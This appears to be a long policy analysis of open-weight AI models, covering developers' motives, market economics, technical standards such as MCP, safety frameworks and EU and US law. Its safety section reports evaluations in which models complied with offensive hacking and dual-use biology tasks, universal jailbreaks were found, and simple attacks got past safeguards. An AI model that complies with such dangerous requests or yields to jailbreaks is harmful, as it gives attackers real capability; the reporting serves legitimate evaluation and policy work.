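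Chinese developers fit the theory of followers best. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with them at Hugging Face, describes their reasoning in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*. Before DeepSeek's success, managers tended to think they should release a mediocre model and keep a good one private. Then they realised they had no chance in the market without open releases. Moonshot had been spending tens of millions of yuan a year on advertising, but the users this attracted soon left. A top score among open models proved to be better advertising and also attracted researchers who wanted credit for their work.

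If Wang is right, a follower gains mostly attention and recruits rather than improvements by outsiders. That gain is less dependable, because a tenth strong open model will attract less attention than the first.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave his reasons for open release in a meeting of almost four hours with investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026. Transcripts circulated in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed them. According to *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liang said that the company's vision requires openness and that its strongest models will probably stay open. He saw no conflict between openness and earning money, because few of the companies that can download a model can run it as cheaply as DeepSeek. DeepSeek aims to set prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten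 months, which he called a reasonable profit.

Liang also described openness as a way to keep the team together. In remarks collected in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he says that open release means giving up some profit, and that this gives employees a sense of achievement. He told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest he could not compromise on. This fits the game, in which a company gains from opening partly because recruitment becomes easier.

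Liang's stated goal doesn't fit the assumption by Mladenovic and colleagues that the winner takes all. He said the AI market would be too large for any company to monopolise and that a small share would be enough. A company content with a small share has less to fear from helping its rivals. DeepSeek doesn't match any of Xu's three strategies either. It combines low prices with freely downloadable weights, while Harvest pairs full openness with a high fee and Dominate pairs a low fee with some restriction.

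Liang was asking investors for billions, so he had good reason to present openness as compatible with profit. The openness section of elsewhere's collection is headed with a remark that openness is the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, so the policy could change as the company grows. We would learn more from what DeepSeek does if it ever has the best model in the world. Publishing those weights would be strong evidence against the game, and withholding them would suggest that Liang's principles depended on being behind.

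For now, openness costs DeepSeek some revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its models on their own machines, because its licence allows that for free. Its largest source of income is businesses that pay it to run the models for them, and Liang spoke of a few hundred million dollars from them this year. Wang says that hosting companies and chipmakers profit from open models while their developers do not, and that Moonshot and MiniMax tightened their licences for this reason.

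### What a free model gives a newcomer

A company that wants to build a product can start from open weights and adapt them. Stanford HAI, a research institute, says such companies can choose from dozens of models.

Open weights also give new companies an alternative to closed suppliers, which can save them money even if they never switch. A company that relies on a closed model has little recourse if the developer raises the price or changes how the model behaves, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose a startup could run an equally good open model for $60,000 a month, plus a one-time cost of $120,000 to move its product over. That averages $70,000 a month over the first year. If its closed supplier charges $100,000 a month, the startup can credibly threaten to leave, and the supplier has to cut its price to about $70,000 to keep it.

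The size of the discount depends on the cost of switching. If the startup's engineers have spent two years fitting the product to Claude and switching would cost 600,000 dollars, the alternative comes to 110,000 dollars a month, and the startup can't credibly threaten to leave. Xu and colleagues similarly advise companies to ask what would remain useful after a switch. Open weights guarantee that a company can keep using its current model, but they don't help its staff apply their experience to a different one.

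Open weights are a better fallback than rival closed models because no developer can withdraw them and several hosts can compete to run them.

### What newcomers still have to pay for

A free model doesn't come with computing power, data, customers or staff. Companies that train models have needed enormous sums to get these. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about 7.4 billion dollars, according to Sinocism (2026). That is about 1,300 times the 5.6 million dollars of computing time that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The two figures measure different things, but the smaller one isn't the full cost of entering the market, because it leaves out nearly everything a developer has to pay for.

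According to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026), investors had reportedly offered DeepSeek another 100 billion yuan by October, and Moonshot's latest round valued it at about 50 billion dollars.

Companies that build products on other developers' models can start with far less money. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, raised 8 million dollars in an early round in October 2023. In November 2025, after Cursor had become popular, it raised 2.3 billion dollars, still less than a third of DeepSeek's first round. Cursor combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. Its early versions relied on OpenAI's closed models, so Anysphere could enter the market cheaply by renting a model and didn't need open weights.

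Even DeepSeek finds data expensive. In the translated transcript published by The Low Down, Liang says high-quality labelled data costs as much in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek can't invest in it on the American scale. Half of its core researchers were working on labelling. He later told another questioner that time was a bigger obstacle than money, because American companies had started earlier. 刘 reports that he also called computing resources the only gap between DeepSeek and the United States.

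Liang was less worried about staff. He expected the shortage of AI talent to ease within two or three years, as shortages of web developers did. Until then, openness helps with hiring mainly at the companies that release models. A startup that quietly fine-tunes Qwen gets the weights but not the reputation that attracts researchers. Liang also said that DeepSeek sells access to its models without salespeople because users come on their own. But those users know DeepSeek for the models it trained, and a company that offers a modified copy of another developer's model still has to find its customers.

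Liang thinks China has far too many companies training foundation models and that three or four will remain in real competition. Free weights may therefore keep it easy for new companies to build products, while fewer companies train the models those products use.

### Who profits when the model is free

A new company that uses open weights still has to buy other resources, and large companies own much of what it needs. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West centre their critique on this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They examine models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power separately. They find that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a system, but it doesn't give them the other resources, so it can't by itself reduce the concentration of power in AI.

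Widder, Whittaker and West argue that openness often strengthens large firms. A company that releases a model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products, and it has more influence if it controls the software standards they build with. It can also present itself as a champion of competition when it lobbies against regulation. The three also think that people carry over expectations from open-source software that AI doesn't meet.

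The economics of complements supports part of this. If a customer will pay at most $100 for a finished AI service and the model costs $60, at most $40 is left for chips and hosting. If the model is free, the companies that sell chips and hosting can charge up to $100 between them. Competition among them would pass some of the saving on to the customer, but a dominant company, such as Nvidia in AI chips, can keep more of it.

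Nvidia may also have a defensive reason. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Google, for example, is large enough to have done so. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is sceptical of nearly everyone in the debate. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have valuations to protect, that academics like himself need open models for their research, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models.

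Complements also affect which open developers can last. Alibaba gives away Qwen and charges customers to run it on Alibaba Cloud, and Qwen's popularity among researchers makes it easier for Alibaba to sell them other things. Moonshot has no large cloud business. If prices for running open models keep dropping, Alibaba can treat Qwen as a marketing expense for much longer than Moonshot can give away its main product. Alibaba's older business is an advantage here, as the hedge fund is for DeepSeek.

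Supporters of open release can reasonably reply to Widder, Whittaker and West that closed models need the same chips and data centres, and that the developer's own charge comes on top. A startup that uses Kimi K3 can switch hosts, while one that uses Claude can buy it only where Anthropic allows. With open weights, the startup still depends on large firms for computing power, but not on one firm for the model. The narrower claim that openness alone is not enough can still be true, but the general claim that openness strengthens large firms becomes harder to defend.

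Open models can benefit others as well as Nvidia. Artzi himself lists several benefits unrelated to chip sales, including a greater variety of models, more privacy for people who run them on their own devices, and less concentration of power.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are also evidence against the critique, because both are young companies that have come close to the frontier since 2024 while publishing their weights. But they had help from large firms. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round and the battery maker CATL put in 5 billion, while Liang supplied 20 billion himself. These investments show that an open developer can attract money even from established companies that could download its models for free.

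The Chinese state also supports developers, though how much is hard to judge. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", yet a national AI investment fund contributed about 1 billion yuan, or 2 percent of the round. Wang mentions smaller incentives, such as a Shenzhen policy that gives people points towards housing for open-source work. Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't establish how much Chinese developers depend on subsidies. If they depend on subsidies heavily, their success is weaker evidence of whether openness can sustain a new company elsewhere.

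## How one company's technical conventions become standards

Companies that build on AI models need shared formats for sending requests to a model, connecting it to other software and storing its weights. A format becomes a ground rule once so many people use it that it is hard to ignore. The last step in the argument for open release is that new companies will set these rules. New companies have set several, but two of the most influential came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their best models closed.

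A convention often starts when a company publishes a format for its own product. Outsiders write tools for it, the tools attract users, and the users give other outsiders a reason to write more tools. Switching to another format then becomes expensive, because a company has to rewrite software and retrain staff. A standards body may take over the format at that point, mostly confirming what people already do.

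The economic historian Paul David explained the QWERTY keyboard's dominance this way, as Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned on the machines offices already had. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the rival Dvorak keyboard is at most 2 to 6 percent more efficient, so typists have lost little by staying with QWERTY.

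### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, worked out when a lead becomes permanent. Suppose users choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A by 2 units and half prefer B by 2. Each technology also becomes more valuable by *s* for every user who has already chosen it. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway if

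*s* × (*A*'s users − *B*'s users) > 2

This happens once A leads by more than 20 users if *s* is 0.1, or more than 40 if *s* is 0.05. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

Until then, the lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, and either technology can win. With *s* at 0.1, a technology that is 10 users ahead has about a three in four chance of taking the whole market. Starting from zero, lock-in takes about 440 users on average. With *s* at 0.05, it takes about 1,680, so lock-in takes much longer when users gain little from choosing what others chose.

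A government or competitor must pay a lot to reverse the result. If A leads by 60 users and *s* is 0.1, someone who prefers B still gets 4 more units from A. A subsidy of 3 for B changes nobody's choice, but one above 8 wins over even those who prefer A. Arthur (1983) warned in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies therefore fail and large ones drive out the dominant technology.

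The market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone chooses A, although B would have been better after 30 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that B's owner could pay people to start using it. The owner would pay the first user 6, the second 5.7 and so on, and could stop after 20 users, having paid 63 in total. Puffert replied that the owner would have to know how quickly B was going to improve, which people seldom know about a new technology.

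Arthur left out adapters, which let users of one technology benefit from the other's users. If an adapter passes on three quarters of that benefit, a lead is worth only a quarter as much, so A needs to be more than 80 users ahead instead of 20. With a perfect adapter, neither technology can lock anyone in. Adapters matter for AI because programmers can often translate between two request formats with a small amount of code.

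### The internet, Apache and Android

In 1977, the International Organization for Standardization formed a committee to write Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a common set of rules for computer networks. British representatives had proposed it partly to help others compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Large computer companies and European governments supported OSI, and in 1988 the US Department of Commerce told government agencies to buy only computers that used it. By the mid-1990s, OSI had lost to TCP/IP, the protocols today's internet uses.

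IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* attributes the failure of the OSI standards largely to the committee's openness. Anyone interested could take part, so rivals brought incompatible designs, and IBM's delegates steered the discussion to suit IBM. When telephone and computer engineers disagreed about how to send data, the committee included both methods, which made the standard larger and more complicated. Companies also had to buy paper copies of the standards, while TCP/IP was free and already worked.

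A free convention, TCP/IP, therefore beat an official one, but researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, developed it, not a startup. ARPA paid programmers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, and in 1983 the agency stopped supporting the older protocol, so its contractors had to switch. ARPA used public money to promote adoption, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected a technology's owner to do with its own.

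The Apache web server is a better precedent for outsiders beating established firms. In 1995, Netscape and Microsoft wanted to control both the browser and the server, the program that sends out web pages. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that Apache, a volunteer project, won because it stayed small and let anyone add features without permission. He exaggerates when he says Microsoft's server was "history" within a few years, since it kept a substantial share for much longer. Apache's developers also followed the web's existing public protocol, HTTP, instead of writing their own. They helped prevent Netscape and Microsoft from controlling the web's rules, but did not set those rules themselves.

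Android shows how an established firm can publish software and still control it. Google bought the startup behind Android in 2005 and later released the core code for anyone to modify, but kept its app store private. Phone makers that wanted the store had to install Google's search and browser too, and to promise not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. Google could impose these terms because phone makers needed the store, even though the operating system was free. The European Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros in 2018 over its Android restrictions, which an EU court reduced to 4.125 billion in 2022.

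### OpenAI's request format

A program reaches a closed model through the developer's API, an interface that accepts requests in a particular format. Jones's *What Open Responses changes for AI developers* compares the same question in two of these formats. Anthropic's puts the question in a field called "messages", while Google's puts it in "contents" and divides it into "parts". A company that uses both companies' models has to write code for each format and update that code when the format changes.

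OpenAI's Chat Completions format became the usual solution to this problem. TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia among the providers that accept it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* describes how to use Claude with OpenAI's software. Competitors copied a format that programmers already knew, without the involvement of a standards body.

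OpenAI later turned a newer version of its format into a shared specification called Open Responses. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) says he had hoped for a specification based on Chat Completions, because so many products already used it, but thought the newer format suited reasoning models better. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* notes that competitors would have to adapt to OpenAI's approach if the plan succeeds.

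That gives OpenAI a limited advantage. Databricks, which hosts models for businesses, already translates requests in the Open Responses format for Claude and Gemini. A common format also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI. DeepSeek tells programmers in *Your First API Call* that they can keep using OpenAI's software and reach DeepSeek's models by changing the configuration. A customer who has written thousands of lines of code for OpenAI can therefore try a cheaper model in an afternoon, though getting equally good answers from it may take longer.

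### Anthropic's Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to files, databases and other software. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 applications to 50 data sources would require programmers to write 500 connections. With one, each application and each source needs only a single connection, or 60 in all. The developer of an eleventh application can then reach all 50 sources by writing one connection, which is a strong reason to use the same protocol as the others.

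OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* compares this to Apple's decision to put only USB ports on the 1998 iMac, which made accessory companies adopt USB. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers (programs that give AI applications access to a tool or source) by December 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP by then.

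Anthropic then gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. This reassures competitors that Anthropic can't start charging for the protocol or close it. But Anthropic said the project's decision-making would stay the same, and MCP's lead maintainer still worked at Anthropic in October 2026.

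Maintainers have power because their changes create work for everyone else. The revision explained in *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) removed the continuous sessions that the original design relied on, so people who had built MCP servers had to adapt them. An open protocol can also leave a few suppliers dominant. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues) examined 2,874 MCP servers and found that ten of them had 45.7 percent of all the stars users had given them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars are more like bookmarks than a measure of use, but so much concentration is unlikely to be an accident.

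### File formats, software libraries and licences

The safetensors file format is the convention most closely tied to open weights. People used to share models in formats that could contain programs, so opening a downloaded model could run malicious code. Hugging Face created safetensors to store weights without that risk. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the danger became unacceptable as sharing models became central to the field. Open release created the need for a standard, and a young company met it. However, Hugging Face's influence came mainly from hosting other developers' models, and its own models are minor.

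PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to build and train models, came from an established firm. Meta released it in early 2017, more than a year after Google released a competing library, TensorFlow. TensorFlow's early lead and Google's backing did not lock researchers in. They found PyTorch easier to use, and by 2019 it had overtaken TensorFlow in research papers. Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in 2022. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) lists PyTorch alongside safetensors and vLLM, a popular program for running models.

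Developers of open models have had more influence over licences. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve competing models. The French startup Mistral released its first model that September under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions. Alibaba used the same licence for many Qwen models, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the equally permissive MIT licence. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 when it published gpt-oss that August.

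These companies made permissive terms normal for open weights, but a university and a software foundation had written the MIT and Apache licences for ordinary software long before. Arthur's theory also fits licences poorly. Lawyers save some time when they already know the terms, but a company can easily use one model under Apache and another under custom terms, so developers are not locked into the convention. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 shows that a developer with a popular model can easily abandon it.

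| Convention | Who established it | New company? | Open to others? | That company's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat Completions | OpenAI | Yes | Others could copy it, but OpenAI controlled it | Best ones closed |
| MCP | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| safetensors | Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Open, but minor |
| PyTorch | Meta | No | Yes | Some open, some closed |
| Permissive licences for weights | Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others | Mostly | Yes | Mostly open |

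### Opening an interface and opening a model

New companies established most of these conventions, which supports the half of the claim about open release that says new companies can set the rules. But a company can set a standard without releasing its model openly, and there are good reasons why closed developers have done well at it.

An open interface complements a closed model. When someone writes an MCP server for a hospital's records system, Claude becomes more useful to hospitals and Anthropic can sell more of it. ChatGPT also becomes more useful, but Anthropic still has Claude to sell. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, other companies could sell Claude too.

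A closed developer chooses the interface customers use to reach its model, but once a developer publishes weights, whoever runs them makes that choice. Programs such as vLLM and Ollama accept requests in OpenAI's format whether the downloaded model comes from Alibaba or Meta. A developer that releases its weights therefore gives up one of the main ways to establish a convention.

O'Reilly goes further and calls open weights "just table stakes". He argues that a market's openness depends on how easily customers can replace one component with another. He quotes the engineer Addy Osmani, who says that the people he works with constantly rewrite the software around the model, but hardly any of them modify its weights. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expect companies to lock in users by hoarding their data as models become interchangeable, and propose open protocols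 to prevent this.

They are right about what most programmers do, but a common interface is only useful to customers who have another model to switch to, and open weights guarantee that they do. When Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, MCP could make it easier to connect a replacement, but customers still needed another model to connect.

### Influence through Chinese open models

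Because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, some people expect China to gain influence over technical standards. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* argues that each installation of a model can draw developers, tools and training methods towards the company or country behind it.

This has happened with the internal design of models. When a developer publishes a new design, programmers have to update vLLM and similar software to support it. Later models with the same design can reuse most of that work, so each new model makes the design more attractive, as in Arthur's theory. DeepSeek's latent attention has benefited from this. Researchers' reliance on Qwen may have a similar effect on training methods.

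DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all accept OpenAI's API format, and DeepSeek supports Anthropic's as well. DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* says the company added this support to meet demand from people who use Anthropic's tools. These choices are the best evidence that popular open models don't give their makers power over interfaces. If the models did, DeepSeek should have been able to introduce its own format and expect others to follow. Instead, it fitted its models to American conventions, which makes them easy to adopt but also easy to replace with an American model.

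American companies have also led the new standards body, the Agentic AI Foundation. All eight founding platinum members listed by Willison (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation* are American, and each paid 350,000 dollars. Chinese companies have since joined. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) accepted OpenSandbox, Alibaba's software for running AI agents in isolation, along with OpenAI's Open Responses. In a separate announcement, the foundation (2026) reported that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had become a gold member. Alibaba is thus gaining influence over standards by contributing software, as its American competitors do, and it could have done so without releasing Qwen.

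The evidence that open release also gives the Chinese government influence is weaker, partly because users can retrain the models they download. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Most users won't retrain the model themselves, so the original's political omissions may still spread widely. That would influence what people read, but it wouldn't give Beijing control of a technical standard.

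Chips may give the Chinese government a better way to influence standards. If it persuaded developers to design their models for Huawei's chips first, companies abroad that wanted to run those models cheaply would have a reason to buy Chinese hardware. DeepSeek took a small step in this direction in August 2025, when it said it had chosen a number format for its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. But even that format came from a standard that Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft and others had published in 2023.

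## Who sets safety practice and law for open models

A company that ignores a popular technical convention makes its own product harder to use, so these conventions need little outside enforcement. Safety practices need more, because a developer that skips a month of testing reaches the market sooner, and some customers prefer a model that refuses less. A young company can therefore introduce a safety practice and find that rivals ignore it until a government or a large customer requires it.

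### What three young companies started

A company that withholds a model can delay public access only until someone else publishes an equivalent. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published a version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

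The delay made it respectable to withhold a model for safety reasons, though some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI went further with GPT-3 in 2020, selling access but keeping the weights private, and it did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Before that release, it fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

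Z.ai revived staged release in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. By comparison, OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for almost nine months.

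In August 2022, the London startup Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with academic researchers and the company Runway. OpenAI had kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, behind a waiting list since April. It dropped the list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, though it credited better safety systems rather than competition. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited harmful uses, but anyone could switch off the safety filter by editing the code, and people soon used it to make sexual images of real people and of children.

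Stability removed most sexual images from the training data for the second version. Many users complained and kept using the first version, which was more dangerous. Open release of image models became common, but Stability ran short of money. Its founder resigned in March 2024, and the company now charges larger businesses for a licence.

Anthropic had the most influence on law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards required for models that have them. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

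Governments then began to require safety frameworks. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the EU's code of practice for advanced models, developers should also have a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could write a sample framework for a hypothetical developer by combining a draft of the code with the common elements of companies' existing policies.

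A voluntary document from one startup, Anthropic, became a model for legislation in two years. Lawmakers adopted the duty to publish a plan but left out the promise to stop. Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

### How evaluators rate open and closed developers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, despite Zhipu's promise in Seoul, which carried no penalty if broken.

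Refusals are only part of safety. A model that refuses every hacking task also refuses people trying to secure their own systems. Closed models have weaknesses too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though xAI and Google can at least patch them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a milder verdict on GLM-5.2, calling its safeguards and security "mixed" in an assessment completed on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. The safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. However, GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak, and harder to hijack as an agent, than the other Chinese open-weight models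 CAISI had evaluated. CAISI tested only attacks by prompt, not the removal of safeguards by someone who has the weights.

Z.ai's two-week delay doesn't seem to have made the next model much harder to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, so an independent test would be more convincing, but their result is consistent with what CAISI found for the previous version.

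Z.ai does much better in a rating by the Swiss group EuroSafeAI, because that rating measures different risks. The group's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives GLM-5 a "fair" 63 out of 100. The model scored 73 on human rights, 96 on resisting uses such as propaganda and surveillance, 82 on resisting authoritarianism and 0 on fidelity to historical facts. None of these scores covers hacking or biological weapons, so a buyer can't use the overall grade to judge the dangers SaferAI tested.

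### Open, new, behind or Chinese?

Z.ai publishes its weights, is fairly young, trails the frontier and works under Chinese law. Any of these could explain its weak safeguards, so it helps to compare several developers. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published grades for eight companies. Its panel of experts considered the companies' risk assessments, safety frameworks, governance and other practices.

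| Developer | Main models in 2025 | Founded | Country | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Closed | 2021 | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2015 | United States | C+ |
| Google | Closed | 1998 | United States | C |
| xAI | Mostly closed | 2023 | United States | D range |
| Meta | Open-weight | 2004 | United States | D range |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | 2019 | China | D range |
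| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 2023 | China | D range |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | 1999 | China | D range |

A company's age explains very little about its grade, since Anthropic is one of the youngest companies and Alibaba one of the oldest. Chinese law can't be the whole explanation, because xAI and Meta also got low grades. All four open-weight developers have low grades, but so does xAI. In July 2025, when Meta still published its weights, SaferAI rated Meta's risk management slightly above Google DeepMind's.

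The explanation that best fits the grades is that the low-scoring companies are behind the frontier. The three companies with the highest grades were also the leaders in 2025. A follower has less money for safety staff, and until recently its models could do less harm. It can also compete by being more permissive. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, suspected that Z.ai had rushed out GLM-5.2 to take advantage of researchers' anger at Anthropic's restrictions on Claude.

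If lagging behind is the main cause, followers should become more careful as their models become more dangerous. There are some signs of this. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months after it released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But eight companies are too few to settle the question, and the grades depend partly on publishing documents, which is easier for a rich company.

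National law probably affects which risks a developer takes seriously. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, said in effect in The Next Web that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. GLM-5's scores suggest the same. A model trained to satisfy those rules might well resist spreading propaganda for users and still give an official version of history. Chinese researchers do study catastrophic misuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in February, assesses such dangers. But commercial developers seem to lack a reason to act on that assessment.

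Open release rules out only some precautions, such as filtering requests and closing accounts. A developer can still test the model before release, publish the results and remove dangerous training data. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss and Moonshot's data filtering both suit a model that other people will modify.

### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules for open models. Since August 2025, a company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or the information for businesses, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary.

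The Act's test for "open source" is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's because it doesn't require full information about the training data. The developer has to describe the architecture and publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded models whose licences require payment for use or restrict companies above a certain size. Kimi K3's licence would probably disqualify it because of the terms for larger hosting companies. Moonshot would then have to do the same paperwork as a closed developer.

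The exemption ends entirely if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

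6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

That is about two thirds of the threshold. Later training adds to the total, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may have crossed it. But an efficient developer could come close to the frontier and keep the exemption, even if its model is as dangerous as one trained with twice the compute. The Commission can close this loophole case by case by designating models below the threshold.

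Under European Commission guidance, the safety chapter of its code of practice is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the AI Act. The EU has also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, which leaves it unclear who should pay when a company modifies another company's open model and the result causes harm.

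California's law has no exemption for open weights. Under it, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. But the law's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek, whose largest source of income was on course to earn a few hundred million dollars this year, could fall below both limits. A young open-weight developer may escape the law because it is small and efficient.

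### What Washington can do about a free file

After the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Stout, that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a US export blacklist. House Republicans had already drafted a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, as Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported in April.

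These measures would hurt Moonshot more than they would stop people from using its models. As Stout explains, the Entity List restricts what American companies may export to a listed company. It doesn't prevent an American from downloading a public file. The US government put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, for example, and the company has kept publishing models that Americans use.

An outright ban would face other obstacles. The law that presidents use for emergency sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions would have the best chance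 in court. The government could, for example, stop American cloud companies from selling access to Kimi K3, but individuals could still run their own copies.

The US government has much more power over closed models than open ones. It was able to take Fable 5 off the market in June because one American company controlled every copy. The White House also reviews some closed models for cyber risks under a voluntary framework. The Next Web reported that the framework didn't cover open models at the time. American safety checks have therefore been strictest for the models the government can most easily withdraw after release.

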